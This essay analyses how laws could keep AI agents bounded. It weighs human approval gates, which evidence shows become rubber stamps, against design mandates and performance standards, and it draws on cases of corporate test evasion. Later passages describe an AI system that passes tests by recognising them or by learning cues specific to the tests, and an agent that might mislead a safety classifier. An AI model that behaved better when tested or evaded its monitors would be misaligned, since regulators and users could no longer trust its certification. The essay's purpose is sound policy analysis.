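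If the inspectors found all of 29 independently planted violations, the regulator could be 95 per cent confident that they would catch at least 90 per cent of violations like these. It should report the result for each layer separately, because finding 29 missing credentials would not show that the inspectors could detect secret training. The regulator would also have to record how many unchanged versions the inspectors wrongly flagged, how much the inspection cost and how many trade secrets they had to see. Part of the trial should take place on the developer's own hardware, with a team trying to forge the attestations.

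Good results for permissions, scaffolds and deployed versions would be enough to support a law that restricts what a system can do without a person's approval. A law against training long-term planners would also need good results for training records, on runs as large as those the law covers. METR's study of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run could provide early evidence, especially if METR reports how much of the run it could reconstruct.

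## Whether required human approval remains a real check

Existing rules most often limit AI systems by requiring human approval or oversight, so their value depends on how well people check what they approve. A log showing that a clerk approved every payment does not prove that the clerk would have stopped a wrong one.

### What the rules require

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely. The amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context.

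Most of this does not require a person to approve actions in advance. A system that acts by itself while somebody watches with a stop button could comply. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) argues that a stop button does little about an agent that has already placed orders or moved money, because the agent may have no safe state to return to.

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, which could exempt many of the most likely users.

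A second check helps much less if it tends to repeat the first one's mistakes. If two verifiers each miss 20 per cent of false matches and their errors are independent, both will miss 4 per cent. But if they look at the same blurred photographs, and the second misses 80 per cent of the false matches that the first missed, 16 per cent get through. Recital 73 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows both verifiers to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

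Article 14 is binding law, but firms do not have to comply yet. The amendments of July 2026 moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including biometric identification. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Even then, the article would probably not cover the bank's payments assistant, since Nannini and colleagues classify finance agents as high-risk if they assess creditworthiness, not if they only process payments.

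Guidance from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, is closer to an approval rule for the bank. CNA reports that the final version, dated 15 October 2026, tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. The FSB's June draft gave examples, such as requiring one or two people to authorise transactions above a certain value and denying agents direct access to payment systems.

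DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes the guidance as 12 voluntary practices that firms can adapt to their size and risks. It also includes a case study in which a large life insurer tested its AI agents. The agents could be manipulated into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one tried to delete data files, so an approval trigger based only on value would be too narrow.

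### Whether approvers catch errors

In 2022 the policy researcher Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore give a false sense of security. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) also cites his warning that such oversight shifts the blame to whoever clicked "confirm".

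Part of the reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The same essay cites a 1999 flight-simulator experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues. When an automated aid failed to flag a problem, its users missed it 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for people working without the aid.

AI advice can have a similar effect on professionals. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from an AI model. For half the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73 per cent and the others 85 per cent, although all 44 had taken a course on using AI. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but the trial suggests that awareness alone doesn't prevent it.

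The largest recent test of approval itself comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. By default, Claude Code used to ask its user before running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command.

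Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. An automated classifier, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that testers approved. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The drop looks like fatigue, although testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. They also worked on somebody else's code, so they had little to lose. A bank clerk who compares an amount with a customer's message has a simpler job and might do much better.

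Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its agent can run with fewer interruptions. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests make people careless, but wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

Anthropic found that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests in ordinary use. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for a whole piece of work. Some of them may have wanted something different, but the contrast suggests that people pay more attention to one substantial question than to a stream of small ones.

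Many users also remove the check. They turned off permission requests from the start in 25 per cent of interactive sessions. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

People seem to supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's February study, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that experienced users increasingly let Claude run without manual approval. jc-aiwiki, a set of notes on the study, gives the share as about 20 per cent for new users and over 40 per cent for those with at least 750 sessions. Over the same range of experience, the interruption rate rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. Some users had apparently stopped approving actions in advance and instead watched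 Claude and stepped in when needed. This can work when Claude is drafting a program, but for a payment the intervention comes too late.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Across 11,429 reviews over seven months, the approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4 per cent in their latest tenth. The reviewers also wrote 22 per cent fewer comments per review.

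The reviewers whose approval rates for the agents' code rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which fits declining effort better than it fits improving code. The code may still have improved, as the researchers had no direct measure of its quality. Approval of human programmers' work in the same projects fell, so reviewers did not become more lenient towards everybody. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also finds rising approval, but it uses the same dataset and so adds little independent support.

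### How long a clerk can spend on each payment

If a clerk spends 30 seconds on each draft, the bank needs about 83 hours of checking a day, or eleven clerks. A design mandate that requires a clerk's approval but sets no minimum checking time lets the bank cut the number of clerks and still comply.

| Clerks | Drafts per clerk per day | Seconds per draft |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 909 | 32 |
| 8 | 1,250 | 23 |
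| 5 | 2,000 | 14 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 6 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 3 |

Even the first row is optimistic, because it is based on eight hours of unbroken attention. If a clerk can check carefully for only five hours a day, the bank needs 17 clerks.

The clerks also see very few errors. If the assistant misreads one instruction in 2,000, it produces five wrong drafts a day, and each of the eleven clerks sees one about every two days. To meet the standard of one wrong payment in 100,000, the clerks would have to catch 98 per cent of the wrong drafts. If they did no better than Anthropic's testers, the bank would send about 43 wrong payments every ten days, while the standard allows one.

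Suppose the bank instead asked for approval of only the riskiest 2 per cent, as a risk-based trigger would allow. That leaves 200 drafts a day. A single clerk could spend almost two and a half minutes on each, which is long enough to phone some of the customers. If the trigger selects a share *s* of the wrong drafts and the clerk catches a share *d* of those, the number of wrong payments that get through each day is:

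5 × (1 − *s* × *d*)

If hurried clerks who check everything catch half the mistakes, 2.5 wrong payments a day get through. If the trigger selects 80 per cent of the mistakes and an unhurried clerk catches 90 per cent of those, 1.4 get through, and one draft in 50 in the clerk's queue is wrong, which makes it easier to stay alert. But if the trigger selects only 40 per cent of the mistakes, 3.2 get through. With these detection rates, selective approval is safer only if the trigger selects more than about 56 per cent of the mistakes.

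Selective approval also gives up part of the bound, because the assistant would make the other 9,800 payments without human approval. A legislature that mainly wants fewer mistakes could accept that, but one that fears a system acting against its users' wishes would want separate software to apply a fixed rule, such as requiring approval for every new payee, so that the assistant cannot choose which drafts a person sees.

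### Human involvement in name only

European courts have had to decide when a person's involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person affected, a law authorises them or that person explicitly consents. These limits do not apply if an employee makes the decision, so a firm has a reason to add an employee who approves everything. The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidance that this does not avoid Article 22, because the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

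The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test to Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud and said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that the staff's involvement was not much more than symbolic.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked for information about her score, and SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply even when a loan officer makes the final decision.

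Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court relied on SCHUFA in a case about software that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. A lower court had found no automated decision because counsellors made the final decision. The Supreme Administrative Court sent the case back for that court to establish how strongly the software's result guided them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used in an automated decision about them, which should make it easier to find out how much a score influenced the decision.

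These cases concern whether the reviewer influences the decision, not how well they review it. A loan officer who often overrules the score satisfies Article 22 even if most of those changes are mistakes. The article covers only decisions that significantly affect a person, so it would apply to many hiring agents but probably not to most of the bank's payments.

### Whether an approval mandate needs its own performance standard

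A legislature could require the bank to show that its clerks catch errors, not just that they approve every payment. The bank would plant incorrect drafts in the queue, record how many the clerks stopped, and cancel the rest before any money moved. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

The main argument for this addition is that without it, a mandate guarantees only that someone clicks to approve. Green proposed that agencies should have to justify human oversight with evidence that it works, and planted errors would supply such evidence. If the bank planted 50 a day, the clerks would spend a total of 25 minutes a day on them. Each of the eleven clerks would see about 150 in a little over a month. If a clerk caught all of them, the bank could be 95 per cent confident that the clerk's catch rate was at least 98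 per cent.

A law could instead regulate reviewers' working conditions. Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that oversight is meaningful only if the reviewer has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm. A law could require all three, for instance by capping the number of drafts a clerk may approve in a day, which an inspector could check from the log. But giving reviewers time does not guarantee that they will pay attention. The reviewers whom Yu and colleagues followed took a median of 3.9 hours to respond in their early reviews and 13.5 hours in their later ones, yet they commented less in the later reviews.

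Opponents of a catch-rate standard can reply that clerks would learn to recognise the planted drafts. If every planted draft has an invented payee, a clerk can pass by checking only the payee. The bank also has a reason to make the planted drafts easy to spot, so someone else would have to write them. The standard would also need to limit wrong rejections, because a clerk who rejects anything doubtful will catch nearly every planted draft, but rejecting even one correct draft in ten would delay 1,000 payments a day.

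Planting errors also changes the behavior it is meant to measure, because people search harder when there is more to find. With 50 planted errors a day, about one draft in 180 is wrong instead of one in 2,000. The extra effort is welcome as long as the planting continues, but the measured rate would be a poor guide to reviewers' performance at a bank that stopped planting errors after its inspection.

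A more basic objection is that a catch-rate standard undermines the reason for requiring a person. If software catches 89 per cent of dangerous commands and people catch 14 per cent, a legislature that cares about the catch rate should require the software. Supporters of approval gates can answer that a classifier is another AI system, and may share the flaws of the agent it checks or be deceived in the same way. Waiting for a person's approval would at least have delayed GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks in AISI's tests, but it would have stopped them only if that person read the request.

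A rule that reviewers must catch a minimum share of planted errors is easier to justify for decisions such as payments, where errors are easy to define and plant. For rare decisions that need judgement, such as whether to shut down part of a power grid, nobody could plant enough realistic cases to measure that share. A law could instead require two independent reviewers and enough time for each review, although nobody would know how many errors they miss.

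A randomised trial at several banks could show whether the standard is worth adding. One group of clerks would review every draft under an ordinary approval mandate. A second would do the same job with planted errors, feedback on each miss and a required catch rate. A third would work under the same standard as the second but see only the riskiest 2 per cent of drafts. Independent auditors would compare all the payments with customers' original instructions and count the real mistakes that got through and the correct drafts that clerks rejected.

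At five real mistakes a day, two months of drafts would give each group about 300 to find, enough to distinguish a catch rate of 50 per cent from one of 70 per cent. The researchers would still need many clerks to be sure that the difference did not come from a few careful people. If the second group let through clearly fewer real mistakes than the first without rejecting many more correct drafts, an approval mandate should include the standard. If it caught more planted mistakes but no more real ones, the clerks would only have learned to spot the planted ones. If the third group did best, the legislature would have to choose between having a person make every decision and having fewer wrong payments.

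## How firms get round each kind of rule

Clerks who learn to spot planted mistakes give their employer what it measures. Firms do much the same with regulators, and there is a good record of how they have done it in other industries.

### Why effort moves to what is measured

Suppose the bank pays its clerks ten cents for each draft they release. A clerk who spends 30 seconds on each draft earns $12 an hour, and one who spends five seconds earns $72. The bank can easily count the drafts but rarely learns which mistakes a clerk missed, so this pay scheme rewards speed and discourages care.

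Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model the general problem as an employee dividing limited attention among several tasks. A higher reward for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be, and sometimes the employer does best to pay a fixed wage. They cite the debate over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, in which critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and writing. In 1989 one teacher in South Carolina gave her pupils the answers to the test.

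If a regulator fines firms for failing a test, and safety outside the test also costs money, they have a reason to spend only on what the test covers.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer that cannot measure a job well can restrict what else the employee does. The model predicts, for example, that employers will limit private business during working hours more strictly for a salaried official than for a salesperson on commission. Regulators cannot pay firms a fixed wage, but they can restrict what firms do, which is an argument for design mandates where boundedness is hard to measure. Taking away the assistant's payment credential removes the option of misusing it, whereas a performance standard penalises only the misuse that somebody detects. A mandate works only if the firm cannot get round it too.

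### Two generations of diesel engines

The United States limits how much nitrogen oxide, an ingredient of ozone pollution, a diesel engine may emit. In the 1990s, truck engines had to pass a laboratory test at more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque (turning force), and the limit applied to their average emissions. According to The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2015), the engines passed, but after a period on the road their computers allegedly changed the fuel mix to make them more responsive. The change also reduced fuel use and raised emissions above the limit.

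Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, put the excess at more than a million tons of nitrogen oxides. They cite an estimate comparing this to adding 65 million cars to the roads, and write that the excess emissions may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. According to EPA's *Mack Trucks Diesel Engine Settlement*, seven manufacturers settled with the government in 1998 for $83.4 million in penalties and more than $1 billion in total costs. The penalties came to at most about $83 per excess ton.

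The manufacturers never admitted guilt, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. The Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that the engines met EPA's standards precisely, using EPA's own tests. The engines did pass the tests, but the Clean Air Act also prohibits parts that bypass or defeat an emission control. EPA was therefore protecting its performance standard with a ban on a type of component, which is close to a design mandate.

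Volkswagen did much the same thing from 2009 to 2015. In the *Third Partial Consent Decree*, which settled part of the case, it admitted that its software could detect when a car was on the road and not undergoing the federal test. The emission controls were fully active only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the legal limit, according to an EPA notice described by the law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn. The company sold 11 million of these cars, nearly half a million of them in the United States. One reason to switch the controls off was that they could make a car worse to drive. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, one type of control cleans itself by burning diesel that would otherwise move the car.

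Coglianese and Nash think EPA could have anticipated the Volkswagen case from the earlier one. In their longer study, *The Law of the Test* (2017), they conclude that the freedom people praise in performance standards also encourages firms to find new ways to pass the test.

As a remedy, the 1998 settlement required engines to be measured on the road. But PEER, a group that represents public employees, complained that EPA then withheld several years of results as confidential business information, so outsiders could not check them. The official test also had a gap. When a truck idles or carries little load, its emission controls can cool below about 200°C and stop working well, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Truck Loopholes 101* notes that the test did not include these conditions. A manufacturer could therefore pass without deception and still sell trucks that polluted heavily in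 slow traffic.

### Fuel ratings in Europe

Firms can also game a test without special software. Before 2007 no European policy depended directly on a car's official fuel consumption. The European Union then announced a limit on average carbon emissions, which it calculated from that figure, and several countries began to tax cars using it too.

Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the ratings with records from a Dutch fuel-card company, which covered about 24 million fuel purchases by 266,000 drivers. They define the performance gap as:

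(fuel use on the road − official fuel use) / official fuel use

The gap between actual and rated fuel use was about 12 per cent for the oldest cars in the data and almost 55 per cent for models released in 2014. With a 55 per cent gap, a car rated at 3.8 litres per 100 kilometres burns about 5.9. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that around 65 per cent of the improvement in rated fuel economy since the policies began was false. Most of the drivers had company cars and may not be typical, but that would matter less for the change in the gap over time than for its size. The gap still rose after Reynaert and Sallee allowed for season, distance driven, model and the age of the car.

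Carmakers paid the laboratories that ran the tests. They also removed side mirrors and roof racks from the test cars, taped over seams and overinflated the tyres. Much of this was probably legal, because the rules did not expressly forbid carmakers to modify the test car. An AI developer could similarly submit its payments assistant for testing with more computing time per instruction than customers will get, or with an optional checking model that most of them will never buy.

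Reynaert and Sallee also simulated who gained from gaming the tests. Gaming misled buyers about fuel costs, but it let carmakers comply more cheaply and charge less, which left buyers better off on balance. Buyers therefore had little reason to demand honest tests, although the public lost the promised cut in emissions. Similarly, if a bank secretly skipped its approval step, its customers would get faster and cheaper payments, and most would never see an incorrect payment.

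A firm can also meet a standard honestly and still cause harm that the standard doesn't cover. Coglianese calls this "tunnel vision" in *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, a summary in The Regulatory Review of his 2017 article *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*. American regulators once required medicine containers that children could not open. Many adults also struggled to open them and so left the containers open, which increased the danger to children. Programmers do something similar when they switch off their coding agent's constant permission requests.

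### Parts that owners can detach

In 1977 the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit restraints that would protect people without their having to do anything, starting with the 1982 models. The order was a performance standard, but it worked much like a loose design mandate because in practice only airbags and automatic seat belts could satisfy it. By 1981 carmakers planned to fit automatic belts in about 99 per cent of new cars, and owners could unhook most of these and leave them unhooked. The government then withdrew the rule because it no longer expected the belts to do much good.

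The Supreme Court overturned the withdrawal in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). All nine justices agreed that the safety agency should have considered requiring airbags alone. Five also thought it had dismissed detachable automatic belts too quickly. Unlike ordinary belts, these protect people who do nothing, so they might still have increased belt use.

If a rule only requires a product to include an approval gate, a developer can comply with one that customers can switch off. Many customers will switch it off, though a gate that is on by default will probably still protect more people than one they have to find and turn on.

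A law can discourage people from removing a safeguard by making the rest of the product depend on it. Some modern trucks clean their exhaust with a fluid that the owner must refill, and the engine slows down if the fluid runs out. An AI assistant could likewise refuse to prepare payments while its approval gate was off. But owners dislike such devices and complain to politicians. In 1974 Congress abolished a rule that kept new cars from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. In July 2026 EPA proposed to drop the truck slowdown. Campaign groups argue in NRDC's *Coalition Comments on EPA's Proposed Repeal of Heavy-Duty Truck Pollution Standards* (2026) that this change alone would put trucks with completely uncontrolled engines on the road.

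### Firms that decide they are exempt

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. It requires employers to have the software independently audited each year for race and gender bias, publish the audit, and give job applicants notice. The law is a process standard, but its weakness matters even more for design mandates because they need more exact definitions.

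The law applies only if the software "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the software's output alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or using it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. Two employers could therefore use the same program and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls the employers' discretion "unfettered".

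For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers about four months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York, so the law changed some behaviour. One published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

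These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may not be using the software, may have decided it is exempt, or may be hiding the result, and outsiders cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". The city depended on complaints to find violations, but many complaints may not have got through. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when state auditors made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, 75 per cent never reached the responsible department.

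If a law required approval for payments "decided by AI", a bank could use an AI assistant to draft payments and a script to release them, then claim that the script makes the decisions. A definition that covered every step from the model to the payment would prevent this only if someone other than the bank applied it.

### Compliance on paper

Firms can follow a process standard without learning much about the risk, as the employers that did publish audits show. Local Law 144 requires an audit but sets no limit on bias. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the law also lets auditors decide how to access the software and what evidence to collect.

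Wright and colleagues found 18 reports, but only 13 were different, because some employers posted the same report as their software supplier. The reports omitted a fifth of the comparisons between groups on the grounds that the groups were too small, which the rules allow. One report gave no results for race or ethnicity.

The published results also look too good. Auditors divide each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group, and US employers conventionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Only nine of 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of it, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers with the worst results had the most reason to hide them, because a bad audit can become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit,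 which may cost far more than the law's maximum fine of about $550,000 a year.

DLA Piper reports that the responsible city department reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the state comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The department has since agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the software. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found only 44 published reports by November 2024, and they note that some auditors who conducted such audits do not regard them as full evaluations.

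Firms can also falsify the records on which an audit depends. In a complaint that accompanies EPA's *Consent Decree* (2026) with the truck maker Hino, the US government alleges that the company regularly altered emission test data for over a decade. The case covers about 105,000 highway engines. A firm that can change the results afterwards doesn't need software that recognises a test. An AI developer that keeps its own red-teaming records could alter them in the same way.

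### When nobody intends the evasion

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the emissions test, but an AI system can pass a test without having the intended behaviour even if nobody at the company planned it.

Suppose a developer trains the payments assistant to wait for approval in thousands of simulated banks. In every simulation, the screen displays the word "pending" until a clerk decides. The assistant may learn to wait for that word to disappear rather than for a person to decide. It would then pass any test built from the same simulations, but pay without waiting at a bank whose screen displays "queued". A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them is more worrying, because changing a few words on the screen may not expose it.

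Investigators can prove deliberate evasion from code, emails and witnesses, and fines can deter it. An unintended failure leaves no such evidence. A fine might make the developer search harder for the fault, but the search may not find it. A law modelled on the ban on defeat devices could miss unintended failures if it required proof of intent. Regulators should be able to withdraw a certificate whatever the cause, and keep the heaviest penalties for firms that knew about the fault. A developer that discovers the fault and sells the assistant anyway is behaving much as Volkswagen did.

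Repeated testing blurs this distinction. Suppose an unsafe version of the assistant has a 10 per cent chance of passing the official test by luck. If a developer submits 20 unsafe versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

A developer may keep submitting new versions of a system until one passes the test, and may sincerely believe that each is an improvement. A regulator can guard against this by recording every attempt, using new test cases each time, and possibly making the test stricter after each failure.

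### Which evasions are cheapest and easiest to detect

The table applies these cases to the four kinds of rule for bounded AI. A company facing a liability rule could run its agents through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing, which companies facing the other kinds of rule do not need to do.

| Rule | Likely evasion | Sign to look for | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance standard | The firm submits a specially prepared version | More violations in use than in the test | Buy the product as a customer would, and test that |
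| Performance standard | The firm retrains and resubmits until a version passes | Many attempts and a narrow pass | Record every attempt and use new test cases |
| Performance standard | Nobody cheats, but the system learns only the test | Results change when testers alter irrelevant details | Vary the tests, check training records and monitor use |
| Design mandate | Customers can switch the approval gate off | Payments without a matching approval | Let a separate service hold the credential and release only approved payments |
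| Design mandate | The firm declares its product exempt | Similar products with different legal status | Make firms register exemptions and give reasons |
| Process standard | The firm files a copied or superficial risk analysis | Near-identical plans that never delay or change a product | Have the regulator repeat a random share of the audits |
| Process standard | The firm falsifies its records | Records that conflict with a supplier's or customer's | Collect data directly from other parties |
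| Liability rule | A subsidiary with few assets runs the agents | Heavy use of agents by a company with little capital | Require insurance or make the parent company liable |

Claiming an exemption is probably the easiest of these, since it may require only a lawyer's memo. A firm can switch off a gate by changing a setting, and copy a risk analysis in an afternoon. Deliberately building a system that behaves differently in tests requires skilled staff, who might later talk to investigators. When training produces such a system by accident, it happens without any effort from the firm.

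Missing approvals are the easiest evasion to detect, as long as the payment network gives the regulator its own list of payments. False exemptions are hard to find from outside, as the New York researchers discovered, but a register that included every firm claiming to be exempt would give the regulator a list of firms to check. Superficial risk analysis takes more skill to recognise, because the reviewer has to know what is missing. A system that behaves well whenever it recognises a test is the hardest to catch, since neither the firm nor the regulator may have any record that it behaves differently in use. A design mandate that restricts permissions is therefore easy to evade but offers the best chance of exposing evasion, while a performance standard for a capable system is harder to evade but makes evasion harder to detect.

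Regulators also have to act on the violations they detect. Heavy Duty Trucking complains that EPA knew about Volkswagen's excess emissions in May 2014 but accepted the company's explanation and its promise of a fix. EPA did not issue its notice of violation until September 2015. A law on bounded AI could prevent such a delay by automatically suspending a system's certificate once its rate of unauthorised actions in use exceeded the limit. The firm would then have to prove that the figures were wrong.

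## When a firm will keep the costlier bounded design

Every evasion costs something, even if only a lawyer's fee for a memo, and a firm will choose one only if it expects it to cost less than complying. A small model with invented dollar figures can illustrate when the bank would keep its clerks.

### The bank's calculation

Let k be how much more the bounded assistant costs the bank each year than the autonomous one. At $40 an hour, 83 hours of checking a day cost about $1.2 million a year. The bank also loses $1.7 million of business to rivals that offer instant payment. But the clerks catch nearly all of the roughly 1,800 payments the assistant gets wrong each year. Each would have cost the bank $500 to put right, so the clerks save it $0.9 million. That makes k $2 million.

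Under a performance standard, the bank could dismiss the clerks and spend an amount g each year on getting the autonomous assistant through the official test. If the assistant breaks the standard in use, there is a chance q each year that the regulator finds out and imposes a penalty P. The bank keeps the bounded design only if:

k < g + qP

Under a design mandate, the bank could spend an amount e on appearing to comply, for instance by writing a script that releases payments under a clerk's login. An inspection finds the script with probability d. The bank keeps the bounded design only if:

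k < e + dP

Suppose P is $10 million, g is $0.5 million, q is 5 per cent and e is $0.2 million. In millions of dollars, the bank compares its k of 2 with these expected costs:

| Rule | Expected cost of dropping the bounded design | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|
| Performance standard | 0.5 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.0 | Drops it |
| Design mandate, d = 30% | 0.2 + 0.30 × 10 = 3.2 | Keeps it |
| Design mandate, d = 10% | 0.2 + 0.10 × 10 = 1.2 | Drops it |

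The mandate does better than the performance standard only because inspectors are more likely to find the script than to find unsafe behaviour in use. If the regulator could raise q, the chance of finding unsafe behaviour, above 15 per cent, the bank would keep its clerks under the performance standard too. Under the mandate, the bank keeps them only if d, the chance of finding the script, exceeds 18 per cent.

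### What the test is worth

Whether dropping the bounded design harms customers depends on whether the test is valid. If it is, the bank has spent g on an assistant that stays within its authority. Customers lose no protection, the regulator has no violation to find later, and the bank is $1.5 million a year better off. A well-enforced design mandate would have cost the bank that money without protecting customers any better.

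If the test is not valid, the bank may have spent the same $0.5 million tuning the assistant to the test. Every bank with similar costs will do this. The safer design will then disappear from the market, even though every bank has a certificate and the regulator records full compliance.

A legislature rarely knows which of these cases it is in, but it can work out how much doubt would justify a mandate. Suppose an unsafe assistant does $30 million of harm a year, and keeping the clerks costs society the $1.5 million a year that the bank would have saved. A well-enforced mandate is then worth its cost if more than 5 per cent of the assistants that pass the test are unsafe. Auditors could estimate that share from the bank's records when the harm is misdirected payments, but nobody can estimate it well for a system that hides a long-term goal, which could also do far more than $30 million of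 harm.

Anthropic made a similar choice, without being legally required to, when it replaced Claude Code's default permission requests with a classifier. In its study, the classifier had caught far more of the planted dangerous commands than people had. If those commands were representative of the real dangers, users lost a check that had done little for them. But an agent might be able to mislead the classifier in ways the study did not try, in which case users lost some protection that the study could not measure.

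A vague test can also keep the bounded design in use by accident. Montgomery and colleagues describe a US rule that the crew of a commercial spacecraft must "demonstrate an ability to withstand the stresses of space flight". The rule does not state how often or how reliably the crew must do this. If the regulator might accept a computer simulation from one applicant but require expensive field tests from another, neither can predict its costs. Suppose the bank thinks the regulator is equally likely to accept a $0.5 million demonstration or insist on one costing $3.5 million. The expected value of g rises to $2 million, and with q unchanged the bank keeps its clerks, even if its autonomous assistant is perfectly safe.

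### When equipment is easier to observe than results

Economists who study pollution have long known of cases where d exceeds q. Fullerton (2001) notes that where emissions are difficult or impossible to measure, the authorities can at least require every power plant to install a scrubber, which cleans its exhaust gas, and enforce that rule. The USDA Economic Research Service contrasts discharges from a fixed source, which are easy to measure and closely tied to the damage, with runoff from fields. Runoff is often impossible to observe, which makes the choice between the two kinds of rule less clear. Payments resemble discharges from a fixed source because the payment network records each one, whereas a hidden tendency to exceed authority is more like runoff.

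Hueth and Melkonyan (2003) build a fuller model of this choice in *Performance, Process, and Design Standards in Environmental Regulation*. A firm picks one of several technologies for controlling pollution, then decides how much to spend on using it carefully. One technology brings the firm a private benefit, much as the autonomous assistant saves the bank k. The regulator cannot tell which technology is best or which one the firm prefers, but it knows of a default that is better than picking at random. The regulator can pay to measure pollution or to monitor how carefully the firm works.

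A design standard is never the efficient choice in this model if the private benefit is zero, because the firm has no reason to prefer an inferior technology. A large benefit requires a large penalty. A performance standard works best when pollution is cheap to measure and the necessary penalty would not bankrupt the firm. Hueth and Melkonyan assume, however, that the harm to society exceeds the firm's total assets. The firm then gives up its favourite technology only if that technology is much worse than the best one, and a design standard can do better.

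Hueth and Melkonyan also find a weakness in design standards that applies directly to approval gates. A firm that must use the default technology still chooses how carefully to use it, and unless somebody monitors that, it considers only its own losses. The bank would hire the clerks and hurry them. Combining the required design with monitoring corrects this if monitoring is cheap enough. (They call such monitoring a process standard, which is a narrower use of the term than a duty to plan and manage risk.)

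Their model leaves out e and d because it assumes that a firm told to use the default will do so. A regulator that relied on the model would overestimate what a mandate achieves wherever firms can cheaply fake compliance.

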